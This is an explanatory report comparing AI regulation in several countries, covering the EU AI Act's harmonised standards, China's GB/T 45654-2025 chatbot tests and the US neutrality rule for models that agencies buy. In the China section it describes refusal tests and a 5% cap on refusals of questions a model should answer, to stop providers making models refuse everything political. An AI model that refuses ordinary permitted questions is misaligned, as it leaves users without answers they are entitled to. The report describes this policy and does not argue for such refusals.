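Binding rules also tend to be less precise about what they cover. Only five of the 20 binding instruments define general-purpose AI or a close equivalent such as generative AI, compared with nearly half of the non-binding ones. Precision matters because duties for a model fall on its developer, while duties for a system built on that model may fall on the business using the system. If a rule is unclear about which it covers, the developer and the business can each argue that the other is responsible.

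Most of these texts complete only the first two of the five steps from value to test. None of the 127 prohibitions sets a capability level at which it takes effect, and 56% do not indicate who would notice a breach. Most of the rest either leave the regulated party to monitor itself or mention monitoring without naming a monitor. Only about eight name an outside monitor, such as the police in Taiwan.

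Rules on reporting serious incidents have similar gaps. Schwab and colleagues found 27 such provisions, and 19 of them set no consequence for failing to report. Only three give both a deadline and a consequence. Two are EU law, and the third applies to generative AI in Brazil's courts.

The AI Act and South Korea's rules both set numerical thresholds for training compute. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. These thresholds determine which developers have extra duties, but they don't specify how safe a model has to be.

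The EU has the most complete coverage in the study, partly because Schwab and colleagues drew their categories from the AI Act among other sources, as they acknowledge. The count also measures how much a country has legislated rather than how strictly, since each section of a law normally makes one record, whether it is a firm ban or a vague recommendation.

### Seven countries and an Indigenous framework

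The table compares the values in each country's main AI policy document or bill with the duties that were binding in mid-2026. Its last row covers principles that Indigenous organisations wrote for data about their peoples.

| Framework | Values named | Binding duty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Trust, in the title of its AI law | AI businesses must assess and manage risks | The science ministry |
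| Japan | Human-centred AI | No penalties for companies under its AI law | The government, by requesting and publishing information |
| India | Trust, people first, fairness, accountability, safety | Online platforms must report certain offences involving AI-made material | The authority responsible for the offence |
| Singapore | Trust, accountability, public good | No realistic fakes of election candidates | The official who runs the election |
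| Brazil | Human rights and democracy, in a bill | Courts must report harm from generative AI within 72 hours | Judicial authorities |
| United Kingdom | Safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, contestability | No duty on developers to assess or test models | Existing regulators, each in its own sector |
| Kenya | Ethics, equity, inclusion | None until its AI bill passes | No AI-specific body yet |
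| CARE Principles | Collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility, ethics | None imposed by a state | The community that the data concern |

The duties in national AI rules have little in common, although the values column suggests broad agreement. South Korea is the only country in the study by Schwab and colleagues that chose to place binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI, but its AI law creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. Financial companies have one through their supervisor's voluntary guidelines. A further notice for operators of the most powerful systems was out for consultation in July and may fill part of the gap.

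Although Japan passed an AI Promotion Act in 2025, Schwab and colleagues find no binding rules there on any of their four topics. Prabhakar and colleagues explain that the Act relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure rather than penalties for companies. Japan's procurement guideline specifically calls for public bodies and their suppliers to report AI incidents.

India's 2025 governance guidelines rank one good above another, which the EU and NIST lists avoid doing. One of their seven principles, "innovation over restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution, other things being equal. This is some help to an official who has to choose between an early release and another month of testing, though how much depends on when other things count as equal. The binding duty in the table comes from separate rules for online platforms. A platform that fails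 to act loses its legal protection for what users post, but the developer of the model that made the material has no matching duty.

Developers in Singapore work mainly with voluntary guidance, including a framework for AI agents issued in January 2026. Brazil's legislature has been considering a general AI bill for more than three years. Meanwhile, the bodies that oversee the country's courts and elections have written their own binding rules, so Brazilian judges have stricter reporting duties for AI than the companies that supply it.

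Schwab and colleagues rank the drafts in Kenya and Nigeria among the most demanding in their sample. Kenya's bill would place mandatory duties on providers, but a Kenyan harmed by an AI system can't rely on those duties unless the bill passes.

The 2019 CARE Principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance promotes, give Indigenous peoples collective authority over data about them, including data that might be used to train a model. Most privacy law protects individuals, so one member's consent may be enough even if the community objects. A count of the values in national laws would not include collective authority unless a state had adopted it.

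Sometimes a government refers to its values without naming them. According to the AI Policy Observatory's *all country summaries*, published at the University of Zurich, one aim of Australia's National AI Plan is international engagement that upholds "Australia's values". A researcher could code the plan as mentioning national values, but this wording gives an inspector nothing to test.

### National bans and international red lines

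Countries also ban things that international proposals tend to leave out. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement on what AI must never do, reports growing agreement on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of human control over AI, help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities and lethal autonomous weapons. Schwab and colleagues found that only 43% of the prohibitions they mapped fall within those areas.

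Surveillance is the clearest omission from the campaign's six areas. Of 12 national and EU bans on surveillance practices, nine fall outside them. Eight of those nine are in the AI Act, including the bans on scraping images of faces and on using biometric data to infer people's political opinions. The campaign mentions mass surveillance elsewhere as an example of a red line, so the omission doesn't mean that its organisers are indifferent to it.

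Schwab and colleagues found only one ban concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capabilities. They excluded defence and national security law, where such rules may exist but are often unpublished. Their explanation is still plausible: legislators ban most readily where criminal law or online safety law already gives them a model.

National bans also target uses of AI (90 provisions) much more often than its capabilities (24). This affects when compliance can be checked, because testers can look for a dangerous capability before a model is released, but authorities can only catch a forbidden use once someone has attempted it.

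### Laws that never mention AI

The mapping by Schwab and colleagues lists no provisions from South Africa, whose government withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026. South Africans still have some protection, because the country's data protection law applies whether or not the company handling their personal data uses AI. Schwab and colleagues excluded such general laws to isolate rules that respond to general-purpose AI.

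The British government has gone much further in relying on general law. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the United Kingdom had effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without passing a law to do so. Breese (2026) reports in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* that Narayan argued the country lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that its copyright rules make it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", despite growing pressure for a law on the most advanced models.

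The argument shows why a low count of AI provisions doesn't prove that a country leaves AI unregulated, but it is a weak argument about safety. Copyright protects authors, and a developer could comply with it by buying licences for its training data, without testing the model at all. A shortage of data centres can end, and neither obstacle stops people in Britain from using a model trained abroad.

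## How the EU turns its AI Act into technical standards

Unlike the United Kingdom, the EU has passed an AI law, but it relies on technical standards for most of the metrics and pass marks an inspector would need. The European Commission explains in a February 2026 reply to an inquiry into AI standards that, since 1985, the EU has limited product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. The details for a lift mostly concern parts such as cables and brakes, but those for hiring software could include how many good applicants it may wrongly reject.

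### From a request to a legal presumption

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the harmonised standards for the AI Act. Each standard goes through six steps:

1. The Commission requests standards and lists the legal duties they should cover. It first did so for AI in 2023, before the Act had passed, and it amended the request in 2025. A guide by the European Commission names ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
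2. A committee called JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, writes a draft. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the Act, but they have no vote and don't write any of the text.
3. The national bodies open the draft to public enquiry, when anyone can comment. They later hold a formal vote on it.
4. The Commission assesses whether the finished standard does what the Act and the request require.
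5. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
6. From then on, a provider who follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that thinks the provider is breaking the law has to prove it. The presumption covers only the duties listed in an annex, which matches the standard's clauses to the Act.

A provider may show compliance without following the standard, but Bisconti and Galisai note in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) that it then has to defend its own approach point by point. Most companies will presumably prefer to follow the standard, which gives the people who write it a lot of influence over what the law means in practice.

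The Commission has some control over the standards. Its checklist for the fourth step requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices and to contain reproducible tests. In February 2025, about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the draft AI standards. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

The Commission also refused to accept an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the Act's duty to run a quality management system, partly because the standard uses "risk" in a different sense. The standard covers risks to the company, such as a lawsuit from a rejected applicant, while the Act covers harm to the applicant.

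After the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can still object to it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. If a standard is inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" instead, though it said in its reply that it had no plans to do so.

### Who judges whether a risk is acceptable

These steps can leave much undecided, as the duty to keep residual risk acceptable shows. Article 9(5) applies this duty to the residual risk from each hazard and to the overall residual risk. To meet it, providers must first remove or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then add controls, where appropriate, for risks they can't eliminate. They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Article 9(8) requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance.

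CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on this duty, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228), went out for public enquiry in May 2026. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so providers decide how much risk is acceptable.

Clause 4.4 covers general requirements for these criteria, a process for setting and updating the criteria for residual risk, and another process for the overall residual risk. Clause 4.2 makes the provider's management responsible for the policy behind the criteria. An annex discusses objective evidence, which the draft defines as data that support the existence or truth of something.

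A hiring example with invented numbers can show why the two processes matter. Each year, 10,000 qualified people apply for jobs through a provider's CV-screening software. The software originally rejected 12% of qualified applicants with a career break, most of whom are women. The provider retrained it and cut that rate to 6%. For simplicity, nobody in the table has both a career break and a foreign degree.

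| Qualified applicants | Number a year | Wrongly rejected | More than at a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a career break | 2,000 | 120 (6%) | 20 |
| With a foreign degree | 1,000 | 65 (6.5%) | 15 |
| With neither | 7,000 | 350 (5%) | 0 |

Suppose management has set two criteria. No group's rate of wrongful rejection may exceed the 5% rate by more than two percentage points, and the disadvantaged groups together may have no more than 30 extra rejections a year. Both hazards meet the first criterion, with gaps of 1 and 1.5 points. But together they cause 35 extra rejections a year, so the overall residual risk is too high and the provider must reduce it.

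A rival with identical software could set the overall limit at 40 and pass, while another could allow a gap of only half a point and fail on both hazards. All three companies would have objective criteria, since anyone can check a number, but the draft's scope does not require them to use the same number or even the same measure. If the provider instead compared the shares of qualified applicants who get through, the original software would do well, with 88% against 95%, a ratio of 0.93, which is above the American four-fifths threshold.

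The evidence may also be weaker than it looks. Suppose the provider measured its rates on 500 test CVs from qualified people with career breaks and 2,000 from people with neither characteristic. The measured gap is one point, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.3 to 3.3 points. The software passes if the two-point limit applies to the measured gap, but fails if the provider must be confident that the true gap is below two points. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to require confidence intervals for safety-relevant measures, which would at least make this choice visible.

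### Applying product safety to fundamental rights

The draft is based on "product-safety-focused risk management", which works reasonably well for injuries but is harder to apply to rights. Annex C covers how the protection of fundamental rights varies and how to set criteria for interfering with them. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but adds no requirements.

The hiring tool shows why one criterion may not work for every right, or even for every breach of the same right. EU law allows an employer to justify a neutral practice that disadvantages women if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. If the software marks people down for career breaks, the provider can try to show that continuous experience matters for the job. EU law almost never allows an employer to treat a woman worse because she is a woman. If the software marks down any CV that mentions a women's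 football team, it's hard to see how even one resulting rejection could be acceptable. A criterion based only on the rejection rate treats the two cases alike.

If the Commission cites the standard in its present form, a provider that follows the process and meets its own criteria will probably have a presumption of conformity with Article 9. An authority that considers 30 extra rejections too many would have no official figure to support its view, so it would have to challenge how the provider set its limit. Article 82 of the Act lets authorities act against a system that complies with the rules but still presents a risk, though by then employers may have used the system for years.

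The draft might change before it gets that far. A standard that lets each provider choose its own limit is hard to reconcile with a checklist requirement to leave no room for arbitrary choices. The Commission could reply that a choice isn't arbitrary if a provider makes it by a proper process and gives evidence for it.

### As far as possible, or as far as is reasonable

The imaginary provider has to prevent at least five more of the extra rejections to meet its own limit. Whether the law requires more than that depends on how strictly one reads Article 9. *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compared two versions of this duty while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act.

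The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider this unworkable because a developer can always take one more precaution. They point to EU medical device law, which uses the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider costs when deciding how far to reduce risk. Later guidance said that the European rule did not allow economic considerations.

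The organisations that certify medical devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told their clients to put the cost calculations in a separate document. Manufacturers seem to have kept making trade-offs under the strict rule, but less openly. This evidence comes from industry complaints and advice, so it doesn't show whether patients were safer under the rule. The medical devices law now says that manufacturers need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance between benefit and risk. The AI proposal copied the phrase "as far as possible" but not that qualification.

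The alternative is to ask what is reasonable. Courts in common-law countries consider four things when deciding whether someone was negligent: how likely the harm was, how severe it would be, what precautions would cost, and how much those precautions would reduce the usefulness of the activity. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of speed limits. Driving at five kilometres an hour would prevent many accidents but also defeat much of the purpose of having cars.

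Suppose our provider could prevent ten wrongful rejections a year by spending €400,000 on better training data. If "possible" means physically possible, it has to buy the data and then look for the next improvement. A test of reasonableness would compare the cost with the harm. If each rejected person had a one-in-ten chance of getting the job, the data would help about one more person get a job each year. That seems poor value if the benefit lasts one year, but less so if it lasts ten. The harm is also greater if many employers use the software and it repeatedly rejects the same people, since being shut out of a whole profession is much worse than missing one interview.

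Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest a compromise from safety engineering, where risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this standard, a company can usually skip a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Some practitioners require a greater disproportion as the risk grows. The provider would then need a much better reason for not buying the data than costs slightly above the benefits.

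One objection is that a company will tend to find its own savings reasonable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge this but argue that the stricter wording doesn't avoid the problem. A provider still has to stop reducing risk at some point, and will probably stop at the "state of the art", which may mean little more than what large companies currently do. The new draft standard supports their suspicion, because it defines the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability and adds in a note that this embodies what people generally accept as good practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want regulators and affected people to help decide what is reasonable, with doubts resolved in favour of caution.

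The final Act combines parts of the competing versions. It adopts Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" but omits its requirement that risks be "reasonably" judged acceptable and its proposal to weigh precautions against a system's benefits. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, contributed the limit to risks that design or technical information can reasonably reduce. Recital 65 says that providers should involve experts and outside stakeholders when relevant, but recitals don't create duties.

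Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that "technically feasible" would be workable only if other parts of the article brought in reasonableness. The final text removed some of those parts. Read literally, the final text requires the provider to buy the data, because buying it is feasible. A provider that wants to refuse can cite Article 9(4), which mentions "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the Act's requirements. The standard could settle which reading a provider may rely on, at least until a court rules.

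### Other value choices in the Act

Acceptable risk is one of many such questions. Michael Veale's *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act* lists choices that the 2021 proposal would have left to standards bodies. The table gives some of them, along with relevant changes in the final Act.

| Article | A choice that Veale identified | What the final Act changed |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Which risks count, and whether groups can suffer them as well as individuals | Covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that design or technical information can reasonably reduce |
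| 10, data | Which biases to look for, and who decides whether an assumption is relevant | Specifies biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination |
| 12, logs | How much data to collect in order to monitor a system | No longer says that logging must conform to recognised standards |
| 14, human oversight | How unsure a system may be before it warns the user | Asks that overseers can "properly" understand the system, where the proposal had "fully" |
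| 15, accuracy | Which measure of performance to use, and whether any level is too low | Tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring |

These changes narrow the questions but leave most of them unanswered. For example, Veale points out that school grades don't always measure achievement and crime records show only the crimes someone observed. Similarly, a hiring tool that learns from managers' ratings assumes that the ratings measure good work. The final Article 10 still requires providers to formulate such assumptions, but it doesn't specify how much evidence providers need for them.

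The limit on risks in Article 9 might exclude some of Veale's concerns. Veale asks whether a standard would cover a "target culture", in which staff change how they work to suit the software. If recruiters began to prefer candidates who score well over those who interview well, better management might be the only remedy, and a provider could then argue that the problem lies outside its duty.

Veale also considers systems that must tell users how confident they are. If a standards body decides that 80% confidence should trigger a red warning, it makes a value judgement. If it lets providers decide, Veale says, "they are not really placing a standard on the market at all". That would be too harsh a criticism of prEN 18228, because a provider has to write down its limit and its reasons, which inspectors and courts can examine later. But an applicant who expected the standard itself to set a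 limit on unfairness would be right to feel disappointed.

### Whether a general standard could set the numbers

Mélanie Gornet, who studies AI standards, has found that they tend to return to general principles. Legislators leave the details of a broad duty to a standards committee. If Gornet is right, the committee then passes the duty back to providers in more technical language without supplying those details.

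Bisconti and Galisai explain why a committee might have little choice but to leave thresholds out of a general standard. The risk management standard has to work for both medical software and hiring tools, and an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be dangerous in diagnosis. They recommend general standards that specify what to measure, how to test it and what to document, with separate profiles that set the thresholds for each sector. A profile for software that helps doctors decide which patients to treat first could set the minimum share of serious cases the software must detect.

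This is a good reason to leave a number out of prEN 18228, but it doesn't help our hiring provider unless somebody writes a profile for hiring. The Commission's ten subjects follow the Act's duties, such as data quality and human oversight, rather than sectors. A separate draft on bias, prEN 18283, is also a general standard.

Writing a profile for hiring may be harder than for the sectors that Bisconti and Galisai use as examples. A clinical profile can draw on established ways of assessing health technology, and one for automated driving can draw on existing safety standards. EU discrimination law has no accepted figure for hiring, because judges decide case by case. Sector profiles would make the question more precise, but whoever wrote one for hiring would still face political choices. They would have to choose between measures of fairness that can't all hold at once, and then decide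 how large a gap between groups to allow.

When nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system gradually and monitoring it for harm. A provider could start with one employer and have people read all the CVs that the software rejects. That would produce better evidence about the software's errors, but someone would still need to decide how many are too many.

### Who writes the standards

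The committee's membership matters more if its work involves value judgements. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, claims that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission answers that more than half of JTC 21's experts are independent or come from civil society groups, public authorities or academia. It cites a questionnaire that the committee's own Inclusiveness task group launched in March 2025.

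Both claims can be true, because a company that sends several full-time specialists may have more influence than a larger number of people who attend when they can. "Independent" experts may also have corporate clients, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose whom they represent. The Commission says it has no official statistics on this. The committee's online platform shows it which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs them.

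EU law does give some other interests a place. Four organisations receive EU money to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standardisation:

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU funding a year, for all standards work | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management and quality management |
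| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the Inclusiveness task group and joins technical discussions |

No large technology company leads the working group responsible for prEN 18228. Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights also take part. But the unions have the smallest budget of the four organisations, and it has to cover every subject on which they follow standards, although workers are the people a hiring tool is most likely to harm. The Commission acknowledges that these organisations struggle with the length and cost of the process and are short of standardisation skills. They are also not members of CEN or CENELEC, whose members are national bodies, which hold the final vote.

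The Commission defends a central role for industry because the work requires technical expertise and companies are the standards' main users. This argument is convincing for cybersecurity tests, but less so for deciding how many women a hiring tool may wrongly reject, because software engineers have no special authority on that question.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents. It also proposed rules on balance and transparency like those for the Commission's expert advisory groups.

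The dispute depends partly on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In James Elliott Construction (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed that the Commission must monitor how standards bodies produce them. In Public.Resource.Org (2024), it held that the Commission must disclose such standards on request because of the public interest in free access to the law. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the process of writing standards should be equally open.

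The Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect before the Official Journal cites it, so drafts and minutes aren't law. It added that disclosing the preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards through their members. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because those rules ban conflicts of interest and would exclude any company that makes AI systems.

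That last argument counts against excluding companies but not against naming them, because an engineer can still contribute expertise to a committee when the public knows who employs the engineer. On disclosure, the Commission said only that the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model would have to be assessed. Under their current code of conduct, participants must not reveal who said what or who the others work for.

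The argument about timing is stronger in law than in policy. Once the Official Journal cites a standard, changing it is much harder than during drafting. Outsiders can comment during the public enquiry, but by then the committee has already made many of its choices. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to minutes and lists of participants.

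Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that its review of finished standards was meaningful, and that it was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and she issued a series of suggestions. Her office summed up the result two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

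The Commission behaved properly under the existing rules, but the Ombudsman agreed with the campaigners that people should be able to see more of a process that determines how EU law works. Her suggestions don't bind the Commission, and the Commission considers CEN and CENELEC responsible for their own internal rules.

### Late standards and a later law

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act now has legal effect. Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management systems, on 12 July 2026, and that it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission published its reference. The standard supports Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have procedures for testing, record-keeping and reporting incidents, among other things. A provider can therefore get a presumption of conformity for the way it organises its work, but not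 yet for its judgement that a residual risk is acceptable, because the risk management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft. The standard on bias is also still a draft.

The slow progress on standards has delayed part of the law. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was concerned about the delays and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. It also considered issuing guidance to fill the gaps. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that providers of stand-alone systems such as hiring tools got another 16 months. For AI in regulated products, the duties now start in August 2028.

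There was a practical case for the delay, since providers would otherwise have had to comply before they knew what an assessor would accept. This would probably have been hardest for small companies, which can least afford to develop and defend their own methods. But slow work in a private committee also helped to postpone protections that an elected parliament had already approved. Until December 2027, an applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool has to rely mainly on older anti-discrimination laws and data protection law.

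## China and the United States: rules on the values in a model's answers

The EU's draft standard on risk leaves each provider to choose its own limit. China's standard for chatbots instead sets numerical limits, which apply to political content as well as to discrimination and privacy. The United States also has a rule about the opinions a model may express, but it covers only models that federal agencies buy and sets no pass mark.

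### How China turned twelve values into a list of banned content

Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to adhere to the core socialist values. There are twelve official values, including prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendship. Article 4 also bans content such as incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the Measures with six other bodies. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public.

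Testers need something more specific than a word like "friendship". In early 2024 TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity, published a technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which providers could use to assess their own services. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 grew out of it and took effect on 1 November 2025. As in Europe, companies help write the tests they later have to pass. The standard's text, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek among the drafting organisations, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

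The standard sorts 31 risks into five groups:

- Eight are violations of core socialist values.
- Nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or age.
- Five are commercial wrongs, such as infringing copyright or disclosing trade secrets.
- Seven are violations of other people's rights, including their privacy and reputation.
- Two apply to sensitive services such as medical information, where an answer may be too inaccurate or too unhelpful to be safe.

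The first group restates the twelve values as a list of offences, including inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred, and spreading pornography. A model can pass without expressing patriotism or friendship, as long as it avoids the listed content. This makes testing much easier, because two testers are more likely to agree on whether an answer calls for the overthrow of the state than on whether it is harmonious enough.

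Some of the offences are still vague. One covers "harming the national image", another "false and harmful information", and the last covers anything else that laws and regulations prohibit. Providers must write their own procedures for recognising each risk, so they have to guess what the regulator would consider harmful to the national image, and a cautious company will presumably interpret the phrase broadly.

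### The tests and their pass marks

A provider first builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week. It needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under core socialist values, and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums add up to only 2,500, so the provider decides what most of the library covers. It also compiles three banks of test questions and updates them every month. The standard then sets out these tests:

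| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People check the training data | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Software checks the training data | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model answers questions that might draw out risky content | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| The model faces questions that it should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
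| The model faces questions that it should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% mark is one of the standard's main requirements, while the refusal rates come from an appendix of reference methods. A provider must also reject any source of training data, such as a website, if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

The 90% pass mark is less strict about politics than it looks because it applies to the average across all 31 risks. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has only the required minimum of 50 for each of the eight risks under core socialist values, or 400 in total. A random sample of 1,000 will then contain about 200 of them. A model could give forbidden answers to half of those, answer everything else acceptably, and still pass. The refusal test is much harder to pass by luck, since the model may answer at most 15 of the 300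 questions it should refuse.

The limit on unnecessary refusals prevents a provider from making its model refuse everything political. The questions that a model should answer must include at least 20 on each of 13 subjects, among them China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". Under the standard, a model should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal or unhealthy content.

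A question about the causes of China's famine of 1959 to 1961, for example, concerns history and isn't obviously extreme, so the model should answer it. But the answer must not harm the national image, and the standard also asks providers to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The safest answer is probably the one in the official histories. Users may take that for an ordinary answer, whereas a refusal would at least have shown them that something was missing.

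Providers must also monitor what users type and warn them that they may lose access if they repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy information.

### Filing with the regulator

Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and a filing for any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes TC260-003 as a supporting document that sets a clear standard for this assessment. The provider runs the tests or hires someone to run them, then submits the results, its keywords and its test questions to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. Officials can put their own questions to the model before the filing goes to the national office, which publishes lists of services that have completed the procedure.

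GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, so a company may in principle use other methods. But a company that wants its filing accepted has a strong reason to follow it, much as European providers have a reason to follow a harmonised standard. The authorities can warn a provider that breaks the Measures or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious, and other laws provide for fines.

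It is less clear how well companies comply after filing. CSET questions how closely Chinese companies will follow the standards while rushing to develop new models, and says the standards body has become less transparent. A company has to show its question bank to file, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it still updates the bank every month.

China has since begun regulating companion services, in which a chatbot imitates a friend or partner. The Cyberspace Administration's December 2025 draft, which preceded the 2026 rules, required training data to conform to core socialist values, services to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a human to take over when a user talks of suicide. New York's chatbot law also aims to protect users but has no comparable requirement about values. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, gives guidance on a much wider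 range of AI risks.

### A neutrality rule for models that Washington buys

President Trump signed the American order on 23 July 2025. Its text in the Federal Register, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), begins with the concern that ideological bias makes AI less accurate. It gives three examples from unnamed models. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in images. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for people of other races. A third gave the answer that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

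The order requires agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means answering factual questions truthfully, giving priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledging uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means a model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

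The exception for visible judgments makes neutrality partly a duty to disclose. The order lets vendors disclose ideological judgments by publishing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any question) or similar documents. A vendor might therefore be able to sell a model with a declared slant, although the order also requires models to be neutral, nonpartisan tools.

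That December, the White House's Office of Management and Budget turned the principles into instructions for agencies. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats the neutrality principle almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI". Officials may have dropped the phrase because a neutrality rule is easier to defend if it doesn't single out one side's ideas. But the memo can't repeal the order, so vendors have to take both versions into account.

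### What vendors have to hand over

Under the memo, an agency must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

1. the acceptable use policy, which distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate uses;
2. a summary of the model, system or data, covering such matters as training, known risks and test scores;
3. tutorials or guides for users;
4. a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

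The memo calls this list a "minimum threshold", but it applies only to the documents, so a model with any degree of bias could meet it.

An agency may also request the system prompt, details of content filters and the results of the vendor's own bias tests, especially if the public will use the model. The memo gives the example of prompt pairs on political topics. A tester might ask for 100 short essays in favour of various tax rises and 100 against them. If the model writes 98 of the first set and 90 of the second, the gap is eight percentage points. The memo sets no limit, so the agency has to decide whether eight points is too many.

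The agency may also ask about any changes a developer made to comply with the rules of a government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". That would cover changes made to pass the Chinese tests or to comply with the EU's AI Act. Read literally, the phrase also covers changes made to comply with the laws of New York or California.

The rule doesn't cover national security systems, although the budget office encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It also doesn't cover models that agencies get free under an open-source licence, or chatbots that a contractor's staff happen to use for office work. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

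Orrick's *How Trump's AI Action Plan and Executive Orders Will Impact U.S. Technology* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that if a model doesn't comply and the vendor fails to fix it within a reasonable period, the agency may end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The memo also advises agencies to make the disclosure requirements "material" to payment. A vendor that knowingly exaggerated its bias tests could then owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act, which covers false statements material to payment. Members of the public have no similar remedy, because the order gives nobody a right to sue the government over a slanted answer.

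### What changed in 2026

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In a letter to its contracting staff that May, the Department of Energy (2026) required the two principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models. The department said it aimed to preserve public trust by keeping government AI neutral and nonpartisan. The missing limit becomes a practical problem here because the letter applies the budget office's rules within only one department. If Energy officials accept a gap of eight points and another department's officials don't, the two departments will classify the same model differently.

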